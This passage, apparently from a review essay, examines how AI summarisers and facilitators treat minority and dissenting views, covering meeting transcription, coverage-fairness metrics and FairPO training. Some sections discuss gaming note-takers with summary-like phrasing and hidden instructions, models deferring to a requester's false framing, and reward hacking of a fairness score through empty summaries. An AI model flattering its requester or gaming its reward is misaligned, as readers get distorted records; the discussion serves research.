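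Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) makes the most detailed case. Participants act only four times, writing twice and evaluating twice, always in private, so they never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees. The machine therefore combines preferences instead of letting people form them through public argument. It also treats agreement as necessary, because the process cannot end with a finding that the participants' positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández points out that Habermas himself has called consensus "unattainable" and wanted participants to be open to agreement without being obliged to reach it.

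The point about private participation seems right, since people changed their minds after reading a machine's statement, not after hearing each other's replies. The objection about necessary agreement is a little too strong, since a group statement can describe a disagreement. Palomo Hernández also accuses the developers of having a utilitarian idea of fairness, but bases this largely on a 2022 predecessor that maximised the group's average predicted agreement. The 2024 system combines rankings instead. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that adding up scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and might reward people who exaggerate.

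Their January 2026 paper responds to Sætra, and at most indirectly to Cohen and Kugelberg, Volpe and Palomo Hernández, whom it does not mention. It concedes that private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy of meeting in person, but argues that reaching many more people may make up for this loss. It suggests making the system less opaque by showing participants the reward model's predictions about them and letting them correct mistakes. It also describes the machine's statements as proposals for people to revise or reject, not binding decisions.

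It answers the worry about consensus mainly by defining common ground broadly, as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. This could be a statement of shared values ("We believe ABC") or a description of a dispute ("The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y"). A description of a dispute would address much of that worry and be far more useful to a decision-maker who needs to know about dissent. But the paper gives the 2024 experiments as an example of finding shared values, so their results are weak evidence about how well the machine would describe a dispute.

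Giving everyone an equal vote creates another problem, which Spang and Coeckelbergh point out in the title of their online letter to *Science*, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. People who live on Mill Street have more at stake in its closure than most other respondents, but the simulated election gives their votes no extra weight.

### Feeling included and being included

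Another Google DeepMind team has since tested AI systems that join a live conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, presented at a conference in June, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss in groups of three how to divide a real donation budget of $7,200. In each of three rounds, members discussed three charities by text for five minutes, then each proposed a division of the money. The first experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. It summarised the discussion in one round, and in another it followed a list of principles for spotting problems such as premature agreement. The remaining round had no facilitator.

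The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely anyway, but they did change where some of the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the principles-based facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers suggest, based on the transcripts, that facilitators often repeated one member's unusual proposal, which made it seem more legitimate or turned it into a starting point for the others. This explanation is tentative and doesn't show why this charity in particular lost money. If it is right, a summary in the middle of a discussion can give a lone view too much influence as well as too little. The researchers describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory, though the shifts for this one were too large to be easily explained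 by chance.

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and the reason they gave most often overall was inclusivity. Among those who liked the summarising version best, 90 mentioned it, as did 106 of those who preferred the principles-based version. However, the top reason was clear recaps in the first group and good questions in the second. The measurements from the second experiment do not show the same benefit.

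| Facilitator | Felt heard (out of 5) | Human messages per round | Variance in messages per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 15.0 | 2.22 |
| Summarising | 4.4 | 14.0 | 2.39 |
| Principles-based | 4.4 | 14.0 | 2.14 |

The variance measures how unequally the three members took part, and would be zero if they all sent the same number of messages. The differences between the conditions are well within the margin of error. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

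That may be slightly unfair to the facilitators. Without a facilitator, people sent about five messages each, usually within one or two of that, so participation was already fairly equal. Counting messages also misses the inclusion that happens when a facilitator repeats a quiet member's point and the others take it up. The "felt heard" ratings are harder to discount because they come from the participants themselves, but some people may have felt more included and others less, leaving the average almost unchanged. The researchers recommend measuring whose ideas the group takes up, as well as who speaks and how people feel.

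People may even prefer facilitators that leave them less room to speak. In the first experiment, Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote an average of 226 words per discussion, while Gemini wrote 539 and GPT-5 mini 579. People sent slightly more messages with Haiku than with the others, but they liked it least. A developer who chose a facilitator by approval ratings would have picked a model that wrote more than twice as much as Haiku.

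## Workplace meetings: speakers, chairs and automatic note-takers

In workplace meetings, people interrupt each other, some have authority over the rest, and the summariser usually works from an automatic transcript. Suppose seven council officers meet to discuss closing Mill Street. The head of transport, who chairs the meeting and does most of the talking, supports the closure, as do five colleagues. A junior lawyer says once, "We can't close a public road on these grounds." The software may transcribe that sentence wrongly or attribute it to someone else. The summarising model may then leave it out because only one person said it, because that person was junior, or because the chair asked for the summary. Researchers have measured transcription errors and omissions in some detail, but there is very little evidence on whether a speaker's rank affects the summary.

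### Mishearing the lone objector

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number spoken. The blog post *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* reports that the winning system in an international competition on 315 recorded meetings had an error rate of about 22 per cent with a single device in the room and 11 per cent with several microphones. The post also says that some transcription models invent text during long silences.

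Many of these errors are harmless. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two such competitions, notes that a language model can correct or compensate for some of them when writing the summary. This is presumably easiest when several people make the same point. Suppose a remark survives only if the software gets three key words right, and each word is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. With 11 per cent of words wrong, the remark has a 70 per cent chance of surviving (0.89³), and with 22 per cent wrong, a 47 per cent chance. But if six people make the point, the chance that at least one version survives is about 98 per cent even at the higher error rate. Transcription errors can therefore affect minority positions most, even if the software transcribes everyone equally accurately. A single error could also reverse the lawyer's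 objection by turning "can't" into "can", and the summarising model would be unlikely to correct it because the altered remark would fit the rest of the meeting so well.

Speech recognition is often less accurate for some accents and dialects. If the software got 35 per cent of the lawyer's words wrong, the remark's chance of surviving would fall to 27 per cent. But nobody seems to have studied whose points go missing from the finished summary because of these errors.

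Software must also work out who is speaking. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2025) note that transcription errors can stop it from detecting that there are several speakers. For *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), who work for Otter, a company that sells an automatic note-taker, created 2,126 simulated meetings at invented organisations. They used an evaluation set from this collection to test how well models assign tasks to the right people. Because they had generated the meetings, they knew who had agreed to do what. They gave the models either the audio alone or the audio with voice samples, emails and slides.

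| Models | Input | Word error rate | Tasks assigned to the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, including GPT-5.5 | Audio only | 16% | 49% |
| OpenAI, including GPT-5.5 | Audio and context | 14% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | Audio only | 10% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | Audio and context | 10% | 63% |

With audio alone, the Gemini models transcribed the words more accurately but assigned far fewer tasks correctly, so an accurate transcript does not guarantee accurate attribution. Some of these failures may be missing names rather than wrong ones, since a system given only audio may not have the speakers' names. Even with the extra context, the systems failed to assign about a third of tasks to the right person. Attributing an opinion also depends on identifying the speaker, so meeting notes on who objected deserve some suspicion.

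Courts may trust automatic transcripts less than workplaces do. *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* quotes an April 2026 order in which a federal judge in California refused to consider an Otter transcript because neither side had tried to show it was accurate.

### More omissions than inventions

Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *What's under the hood*, had four graduate students look for errors in 175 summaries of 35 meetings. The meetings came from QMSum, a collection that combines staged product-design meetings (AMI), academic research meetings and parliamentary committees. The students highlighted faulty passages, but the paper reports how many summaries contained each kind of error, not how many passages did. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, did something similar with 200 summaries, including 31 error-free ones as controls.

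Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a finer measure and test newer models in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. They compiled a list of key facts for each of 300 meetings. An automatic judge then checked how many of these facts appeared in the summary, and how many of the summary's facts the transcript supported. The judge's assessments agreed well with people's on a sample of summaries from all the study's scenarios.

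| Study | Models | Unit | Something missing | Something unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What's under the hood* | GPT-3.5 | Summaries affected | 97% | 14% |
| *What's Wrong?* | Five older models | Summaries affected | 81% | 62% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | Individual facts | 63.5% | 2.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5 | Individual facts | 19.3% | 1.8% |

The 97 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because QMSum's own reference summaries condense about 9,000 words into 70, and almost any summary that short will omit something a careful reader considers important. Misattribution was rarer than omission in both of the older studies. It affected 9 per cent of GPT-3.5's summaries and at most 19 per cent of those in *What's Wrong?*, where the category also included other confused references.

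Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that newer models leave out much less. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o, and models released since then may well do better still. But of the 28 models tested, all except GPT-5 missed at least 32 per cent of the key facts. GPT-4o already rarely invented things, so most of the progress has been in completeness. This should help people with unusual views, provided their views count as key facts.

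That is where the method is weakest. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the key facts and then reviewed its own list, and people looked only at the facts it flagged in that review. If Gemini never proposed the lawyer's objection, no person would have had a chance to add it, and a summary without it could still get a perfect score. The list might also include "The team discussed legal issues", which a summary could match without saying that anyone objected.

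Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, seem to contradict the general pattern. The researchers, who work on Cisco's Webex, tested three models on 114 meetings. GPT-5.1 scored 0.886 for completeness, but the highest average accuracy was only 0.583, from GPT-4.1 mini. These scores suggest that the summaries kept most of the content but got much of it wrong. However, the judges compared each summary with a reference produced largely by language models, not with the transcript, so a true detail missing from the reference might have counted as an error. About half of the meetings were White House press briefings, which the researchers found especially hard to summarise accurately. The result is a reason not to assume that the problem of invented details is solved, but it is weaker evidence than checks against the transcript.

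None of these studies reports whether the missing points were objections, so tests on QMSum and AMI show little about dissent. The staged AMI meetings would also be poorly suited to studying it, since people acting out a design project have little reason to defend an unpopular position.

A model can help to find omissions with the right prompt. In *What's Wrong?*, GPT-4 Turbo looked for nine kinds of error. It missed 30 per cent of the errors on average when it had to find all nine kinds at once and explain its reasoning, but only 3.4 per cent when it received a separate request for each kind. It often marked detail as missing where the human annotators did not, but a false alarm does a reader less harm than a missing objection.

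### BlindSpot: 2,500 calls to customer service

The largest study of how summaries treat speakers, *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025), tested 20 models on 2,500 real customer service phone calls averaging 37 minutes. Its framework, BlindSpot, covers 15 kinds of bias, including bias related to who spoke, when they spoke, the topic and the emotional tone. GPT-4o labelled most of these features in each turn of the call and also labelled each claim in the summary. A program then compared the two sets of labels.

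The framework has two measures. If *P*(*c*) is the share of turns with label *c* and *Q*(*c*) the share of summary claims with that label, the *fidelity gap* is

gap = ½ Σ |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|.

When each item has one label, this is the share of the summary that would have to change labels to match the conversation. *Coverage* is the share of the conversation's labels that appear in the summary at all. (The paper's abstract describes coverage as the share omitted, but the formula gives the share kept.)

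Suppose 50 per cent of the turns in the Mill Street meeting are about cost, 30 per cent about safety and 20 per cent about the council's legal powers. In the summary, 75 per cent of the claims are about cost, 25 per cent about safety and none about legal powers. The gap is ½ (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 0.25, and coverage is two labels out of three, or 67 per cent. A summary that kept all three topics but exaggerated one of them could have the same gap, so it helps to have both measures.

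| Feature | Average gap | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 0.148 | 98% |
| Position in the call | 0.161 | 98% |
| Topic | 0.237 | 77% |

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that models represent speakers and positions in the call well, but the coverage figures are weak evidence for this. There are only two speakers, so one claim about the customer and one about the agent are enough for full speaker coverage. Position is labelled by fifths of the call, so one claim from each fifth is enough for full position coverage.

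The speaker gap also can't show whether summaries favour the person who talks most. BlindSpot counts turns, which it defines as continuous stretches of speech by one person. In a two-person call, turns alternate, so each speaker has about half of them, even if one gives long explanations and the other says "okay". The gap therefore measures how far the summary departs from an even split, not from each person's share of the talking. Nor does it show which speaker the summary favours. In a prompt they later wrote to correct the biases they had found, the researchers asked for "key agent responses", which suggests that agents were under-represented.

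The topic figures are harder to trust. An appendix gives a gap of 0.60 and coverage of 48.5 per cent, apparently for the same models and calls, and the paper does not explain why these differ from its other figures. The topics also include greetings, identity checks and goodbyes, which a good summary would normally leave out. Even reliable topic figures would not measure whether a summary keeps the speakers' positions.

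The summaries gave too much space to the early parts of calls and to negative sentiment, and too little to instructions and rapport. They emphasized negative sentiment rather than softening it, perhaps because people usually call customer service about a problem and the summary is meant to record that problem. In a meeting called to approve a plan, the same model might treat the plan as the main subject and a complaint as a digression.

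Service calls also differ from meetings in more important ways. The agent and the customer rarely have to reach a joint decision, neither manages the other, and with only two people there is no majority. BlindSpot is good evidence that a summary can distort a conversation even when each sentence is accurate, but it doesn't show whether a summary of a seven-person meeting would preserve the view of the one person who disagrees.

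With its corrective prompt, which consists of a list of things models tend to miss and an instruction to include them, average coverage rose by 3.6 percentage points across nine models. Most of the models wrote longer summaries, which would raise coverage anyway, but coverage also rose by more than two points for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, whose summaries did not get longer. The vaguer request for equal attention to all speakers had little effect in the European Parliament study, so a specific list may work better. However, an automatic judge scored every model's new summaries lower than the old ones, so a company that chose prompts by the judge's score would have rejected the improvement.

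### The chair, the longest talker and the person who asks

No published test seems to have examined whether AI summaries favour senior speakers over junior ones who say the same thing. The nearest evidence concerns speaking order, which is often related to rank because chairs tend to open and close meetings. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for marking errors in dialogue summaries, includes "speaker identity bias" among its error types, but its conversations are between one person and an AI assistant, so they involve no differences in workplace rank.

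Summaries could plausibly favour the person who talks longest, because that person supplies more of the text. Some of this would be fair, since someone who talks for longer may make more points. But *Time is On My Side* (2025), a study of recorded video chats, found that the man was the main speaker in 56 per cent of conversations between a man and a woman. If summaries gave more space to people just for talking longer, they would pass on some of this imbalance to readers who never heard the conversation.

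The person who requests the summary could also affect what it says. Language models often defer to their users, for example by agreeing with an opinion the user has just expressed. Suppose the head of transport writes, "Summarise today's meeting, where we agreed to close Mill Street", when the meeting reached no such agreement. The model might correct the claim or might write a summary that matches it. Many studies have documented deference in answers to questions, but they don't show how often it changes a record of what other people said.

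Some systems deliberately tailor summaries to the reader. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) describes one that writes a 150- to 200-word summary based on a description of the reader's role and priorities. Its prompt tells the model to focus on what others said, so the summary largely omits the reader's own remarks. If the description of the head of transport mentions deadlines but not legal risk, the summary might also omit the lawyer's objection. Such summaries can be useful as personal notes, but they work badly as the only record of a meeting, because each participant could receive a different account of what the group disagreed about.

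People can also skew automatic meeting notes after the model has written them. In a trial with seven Microsoft employees, Asthana and colleagues let participants edit and delete the notes, and some wanted to use them as a shared document for building consensus. If only the organiser can edit the notes, the organiser can remove an objection that the model reported accurately.

### Swapping the roles

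Researchers could test the effect of rank by having a model summarize the same transcript twice, with the speakers' job titles swapped the second time. In the first version, the person who objects to closing the road is the head of transport and the main supporter is a junior lawyer. In the second, they exchange titles. If the objection is more likely to appear in summaries of the first version, the titles must be the reason.

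A line such as "Let's move to the next item" reveals who is chairing, so a third person should say it in both versions of the transcript. The researchers should also score objections and reasons, not decisions. A manager who says "We'll close the road in May" may be announcing a decision, and a summary is right to give this more weight than if a trainee had said it. But a reason against closing the road is no better when a manager gives it.

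Suppose 200 pairs of transcripts produce the following results:

| Objection appears in | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both summaries | 150 |
| Neither | 30 |
| Only the one where the objector is senior | 15 |
| Only the one where the objector is junior | 5 |

Only the last two rows show whether rank has an effect. If titles made no difference, each of those 20 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Such a split would be reasonable evidence of a small bias, which would have changed the outcome in only a tenth of all the pairs. Human raters should also check whether the summary states the objection as strongly as the speaker did, since a model might mention everyone's objections but soften those of junior staff.

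The researchers could use the same transcripts to test how the requester affects the summary. The instruction would come from the chair, the objector or an outsider, with nothing else changed. To test the effect of talking time, they could add only repetition and filler to one speaker's remarks.

OSynth would be a convenient source of transcripts. Its invented organisations have staff charts that state everyone's seniority, and its meetings are new, whereas models may have seen the older public collections in training. Its audio is synthetic, with each speaker's voice cloned from a real recording, so researchers could have the lawyer make the same objection in several accents and count how often it reaches the summary in each. This would provide the missing evidence on accents.

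### Speaking for the note-taker

*Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, by security experts Evron and Schneier (2025), argues that people will learn to phrase their remarks so that the software records them. It predicts that attendees will speak early, keep statements short, repeat them and use expressions such as "key takeaway" and "action item", which match the headings that note-takers often use. One example is "The key outcome was overwhelmingly positive client feedback." A person who says this at the end of a tense discussion may get the claim into the summary without persuading anyone in the room.

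Evron and Schneier support this with research showing that summarising models give extra weight to early passages, to the start and end of transcripts, and to sentences that resemble a summary. They also cite evidence that models can't always distinguish an instruction hidden in a text from ordinary content. BlindSpot's finding about the early parts of calls fits the advice to speak early. But Evron and Schneier did not test any of their phrases in a meeting. Someone could easily do so by adding "The key takeaway is" to a random selection of remarks and comparing the summaries. Such phrases seem likely to help a remark get into the summary, at least with models that use them to fill in a template, but the size of the effect is unknown.

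The tactic can also be legitimate. Committee members have long asked for their dissent to be minuted, and the lawyer could say, "Please record my objection that the council has no power to do this." That might be the most practical protection for someone in a minority. But it favours people who know how the software works and are comfortable making a formal objection in front of their manager, and a junior lawyer may not be.

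Some of the defences that Evron and Schneier propose could harm dissenters more than the manipulation would. They suggest giving less weight to repeated content, weighting remarks by the speaker's role, and favouring "consensus over fervor". But someone who keeps being ignored has good reason to repeat an objection. Weighting by role would bias the summary towards the chair, and favouring consensus would count against anyone who disagrees strongly. Their proposal to show where each piece of content came from is much safer, because readers could check what the lawyer said.

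Links to sources help only if people use them. *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which 23 reported ever checking a source that an AI tool had cited. Links also cannot reveal a remark that the summary leaves out. Usually, only someone who was at the meeting would notice the omission. The same post describes a trial of Microsoft's AI tools at 66 companies, in which people who had the tools were more likely to join meetings over five minutes late and leave over ten minutes early.

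## Measuring and training for equal coverage of groups

Apart from the Habermas Machine, the remedies described so far change the prompt, the order of the steps or the people who check the result. Between 2023 and 2025, some researchers instead tried to change the model itself. They defined fair coverage of groups, turned the definition into a score, and trained models to improve that score. They mostly used product reviews, tweets and news, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to consultations.

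### Whose words reach the summary

PerspectiveSumm, a benchmark from *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, combines six existing datasets: the Claritin tweets described earlier, tweets about the 2016 US election, Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews, Supreme Court hearings and public debates. Every passage has a group label, such as the author's gender, the star rating or the speaker's name. A program matches the words of a summary to the source passages and works out each group's share of the summary.

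In the benchmark, the proportional standard is called ratio fairness and the equal standard is called equal fairness. The tests used ratio fairness, and a summary failed only if some group got less than 80 per cent of its proportional share. If the Mill Street opponents wrote 30 per cent of the text, a summary would fail if they got less than 24 per cent of it.

GPT-4 failed on about 75 per cent of the Amazon summaries and 97 per cent of the Supreme Court ones. The Supreme Court figure is less damning than it looks because each transcript has three to ten speakers and a summary fails if it covers any one of them inadequately, so the failure rate rises almost automatically with the number of speakers.

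People did no better. Between 53 and 68 per cent of the human-written summaries of Yelp reviews failed, depending on how the program matched the words, compared with 21 to 64 per cent of GPT-3.5's. The wide ranges suggest that the matching method matters about as much as who wrote the summary.

### From shares of words to covered comments

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that ratio fairness works badly when people repeat each other. Most of the seventy Mill Street supporters make the same point about children's safety, so a writer would have to keep restating it to give them 70 per cent of a summary. The paper's alternative, Equal Coverage, lets one sentence represent any number of comments.

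The calculation starts with GPT-3.5 splitting the summary into simple statements that each contain one fact. A second model then estimates the probability that a comment *entails* a statement, meaning that anyone who accepts the comment should also accept the statement. Long documents go through in chunks of 100 words, and the best chunk counts:

*p*(*d*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) = max over *l* of *p*(*d*ᵢₗ, *s*ⱼ),

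where *d*ᵢₗ is the *l*th chunk of document *i* and *s*ⱼ is the *j*th statement. A document's coverage is the average of these probabilities over all the statements. If *p̄* is the average coverage of all documents, *p̄*ₖ the average in group *k*, and *K* the number of groups, the summary's score is

EC = (1/*K*) Σₖ |*p̄* − *p̄*ₖ|.

A score of 0 means perfect fairness. Suppose four people comment on Mill Street, two on each side, and the summary makes two statements.

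| Comment | "The closure makes the school walk safer" | "The closure costs too much" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Supporter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Opponent on cost | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Opponent on principle | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The supporters average 0.5, the opponents 0.2 and all four people 0.35. The score is therefore ½ (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

The measure also gives sensible results for the full hundred comments. Assume that every supporter mentions safety and that the entailment model makes no mistakes. A summary with one statement for each of the three positions covers everyone equally and scores 0, because each comment entails exactly one of the three statements. The writer can get this score without repeating the point about safety or pretending that the two sides are equally large. Without the statement about principle, the supporters' coverage is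 1/2 and the opponents' average is 1/3, so the score worsens to 0.08.

Li and colleagues showed people 25 summaries of Amazon reviews on which Equal Coverage and a proportional measure disagreed. The annotators agreed with Equal Coverage on 17 and with the proportional measure on 8. Using their own test, the researchers found this difference statistically significant. But if each judgement were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time, so the result is modest support for Equal Coverage.

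### Errors that cancel out

Equal Coverage scores one summary at a time, and averaging the scores can't show whether a system always favours the same side. The same researchers therefore proposed a second measure, Coverage Parity. For each document, it takes the difference between that document's coverage and the average for its set, *c*(*d*ᵢ) = *p*(*d*ᵢ) − *p̄*. It then averages these differences over every document from group *k* in the whole collection, and combines the groups:

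CP = (1/*K*) Σₖ |average of *c* in group *k*|.

Suppose two systems each summarise two consultations, with two supporters and two opponents in each. The opponents' differences are the same size as the supporters' but have the opposite sign.

| System | Supporters' difference, first consultation | Supporters' difference, second consultation | Average EC | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
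| B | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

System A gets a perfect score on Coverage Parity although both of its summaries are uneven. Equal Coverage detects the unevenness but can't distinguish A from B. Which measure matters more depends on the reader. A councillor deciding about Mill Street reads one summary, and if it gives opponents there too little attention, giving opponents somewhere else too much doesn't correct it. A parliament that publishes hundreds of summaries should worry more about system B, because it gives the same side too little attention every time.

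When Li and colleagues scored thirteen models on both measures, Gemma 2 27B came first on Equal Coverage and Llama 2 70B on Coverage Parity, but neither came near the top on the other. All the models favoured left-leaning authors in summaries of tweets, but most favoured right-leaning articles in summaries of news. The left-of-centre tilt in summaries of European Parliament debates may therefore not appear in summaries of other kinds of text.

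The researchers separated the sets of Amazon reviews by whether positive or negative reviews dominated, and gave detailed figures for six models. When most reviews were negative, all six models covered negative reviews better than positive ones. When most were positive, five of the six covered positive reviews better. Llama 2 70B, for instance, gave negative reviews 0.023 more coverage than average when they were in the majority and 0.049 less when they were in the minority. This is fairly direct evidence of a lean towards the larger side, although some of the difference could arise because people in a majority tend to repeat each other, so one sentence covers many of them.

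### How FairPO trains a summariser

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) uses these measures to train models. Its method, FairPO, adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common technique that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training makes the model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the rejected one.

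Here a program picks the preferred answers, so no person has to read the summaries. For each set of documents, it builds a pair in four steps:

1. The model summarises the whole set, and the program finds the groups with the highest and lowest coverage.
2. The program removes a tenth of the documents, all from the best-covered group, and the model summarises the rest.
3. It puts them back, removes a tenth from the worst-covered group instead, and gets a third summary.
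4. The summary with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the preferred one, and the summary with the worst score becomes the rejected one.

Removing documents tilts the summaries in different directions, so the pair should differ more in fairness than two ordinary attempts would.

FairPO then gives each summary a weight, to correct any tilt across the whole collection. Let *O* and *U* be how strongly recent summaries have over-represented and under-represented a group. Let *x* be positive if the preferred summary favours that group and negative if it neglects it. The weight for that group is

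*w* = 2 / (1 + (*O*/*U*)ˣ).

If recent summaries have underrepresented positive reviews twice as heavily as they have overrepresented them, *O*/*U* is 1/2. A preferred summary then gets a weight of 1.33 if it favours positive reviews (*x* = 1) and 0.67 if it neglects them (*x* = −1). The program averages these weights over the groups, and for rejected summaries it uses *U*/*O* instead. The model therefore learns most from the examples that counter its current imbalance.

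The researchers trained three small models on Amazon reviews and two collections of tweets. Each of the three collections had 1,000 sets of documents for training and 300 for testing. The summaries were about 50 words long. The table gives scores averaged over the three collections and multiplied by 100. Lower scores mean fairer summaries.

| Model | EC before | EC after | CP before | CP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
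| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.46 |

Training improved Coverage Parity by 62 to 73 per cent, but Equal Coverage by only 12 to 21 per cent. Like system A, the trained models were much less likely to favour the same side every time, but a typical summary was still nearly as uneven as before. This improvement is useful for a website with thousands of product pages, but much less useful for a council with one consultation.

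Training did not appear to lower the quality of the summaries. An automatic judge compared summaries from before and after training, and on average rated the trained models' summaries slightly better for fluency, relevance and factual accuracy. Prompting the models to be fair, instead of training them, did lower quality, especially with Gemma 2, whose summaries lost far more comparisons than they won.

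The fairness gains need more caution because the same score was used to pick the training pairs and to measure success. The independent evidence comes from people who compared 30 pairs of Amazon summaries. They judged FairPO's summary fairer than ordinary DPO's in 18 pairs and less fair in 9. This is encouraging, but a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

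### Speaking for the left or the right

A summary can also give a group plenty of space and still misreport its view. Deas and McKeown (2024) tested this in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* using PoliSum, a collection of about 900 American political controversies. For each one, a model received around ten passages from opinion pieces, half from each side, and had to write one sentence on the left's view and one on the right's.

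The larger models, including GPT-4o, drew mainly on passages from the correct side. But all ten models did poorly on faithfulness. On one measure of whether the source passages supported the summary, GPT-4o scored 41 out of 100 for the left and 52 for the right, while sentences copied from the passages scored about 97. Part of this gap is probably unavoidable, because a sentence that combines five opinions may not match any one of them.

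One example concerns Amy Coney Barrett's appointment to the Supreme Court. The human-written summary says that the right applauded it, while Mistral's summary reports the right as arguing that Republicans broke no norms. Some commentators did make that argument, but a reader of Mistral's summary would not learn that the right was pleased. Presenting one writer's argument as the view of a whole side also hides any disagreement within that side.

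Six political science students rated 80 summaries on whether they captured a side's stance, what the stance was about, how strongly the side held it, how much its members agreed and what reasons they gave. These ratings cover much of what the coverage scores leave out. GPT-4o's summaries got higher ratings than the human-written ones on all five, with the largest lead on reasons, though they were also about twice as long. Deas and McKeown tried to automate the first three ratings, but the automatic scores barely correlated with the students' ratings of individual summaries. They left the other two to future work because agreement and reasons were too complex to automate.

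### What a group label hides

Equal Coverage and FairPO both require a group label for each document. Star ratings can serve as labels for Amazon reviews, as can answers to an agree/disagree question in a consultation. Without such data, somebody has to infer the labels, and any mistakes carry over into the score. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, try to avoid the need for known group shares with prompts that encourage the model to reason about how many people hold each opinion. The prompts improved fairness, mostly in larger models.

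Even with correct labels, measuring equal coverage protects only the groups that someone thought to label. Suppose the summary for the four Mill Street residents now makes three statements: that the closure makes the school walk safer, that it costs too much, and that the money should go to other services. Each supporter's comment entails the first statement with a probability of 0.9 and neither of the others, so each supporter's coverage is 0.3. The opponent on cost entails each of the last two with a probability of 0.9 and has a coverage of 0.6, while the opponent on principle has a coverage of 0. The two opponents also average 0.3, so the summary gets a perfect score of 0 even though it leaves out the opponent on principle.

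The entailment test has further problems because it checks whether a comment supports the summary's statements, not whether the summary contains the comment's points. A resident who gives five reasons against the closure can get full coverage from a summary that mentions one. The test also doesn't detect softening, because a comment that says "I oppose the closure" supports the statement "Some residents had concerns." A comment from someone who favors the closure but worries about the cost would support that statement too, so the softened version may even look fairer. Nor can the test check words like "most" or "twenty", because no single comment shows how many residents held a view.

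### If the score became the reward

FairPO uses its score only to choose among three ordinary summaries. Reinforcement learning would use the score as a reward, so the model would generate many summaries and learn to write whatever scores highest. Any weakness in the score would then matter much more, because the model could learn to exploit it.

Equal Coverage measures only whether groups get the same coverage, however little, so the easiest way to exploit it is to write a summary that says nothing informative. Every comment supports "Residents have views about Mill Street", so everyone's coverage is 1 and the score is perfect. The score is also perfect for "The council met on Tuesday", because no comment supports it and everyone's coverage is 0.

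This problem occurs in practice. In the 2024 tests, sentences picked at random from the source scored at least as well on Equal Coverage as every language model on all five datasets. A random sentence probably has little in common with most of the other documents, so coverage is low for every group and the gaps are small. On the three collections that FairPO later used, random sentences averaged about 3.4 on the scale in the table above, better than any of the trained models. *Fair Summarization* (Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal, 2024) used a simpler score for summaries made of selected tweets, dividing the difference between two groups' tweet counts by the total number of tweets selected. Four tweets from one group and two from the other give 0.33, while three picked at random from each give a perfect score of 0, whatever the tweets are about.

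A reward for fairness therefore needs at least one other term for content, and the balance between terms is easy to get wrong. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a model to summarise an AI agent's past work, rewards summaries from which another model can recover the missing details. That reward alone may favour summaries that keep nearly everything, so *SUMONE* also penalises length. But a length penalty can outweigh the reward for content. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), a model summarised partly finished solutions to maths problems so that a second model could continue from them. A version trained with a length penalty almost never exceeded the length limit, but accuracy on the problems fell sharply. A model trained this way to summarise a consultation could easily cut a rare objection to save space.

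Pushing a model towards one kind of fairness can also make another kind worse. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open models on news from the left, centre and right, and no model family did well on all five measures. In all three families, when prompts asked for fairness, the summaries included a smaller share of the people, organisations and other named things in the articles. If the same happened with a consultation, a more balanced summary might name fewer of the groups that objected.

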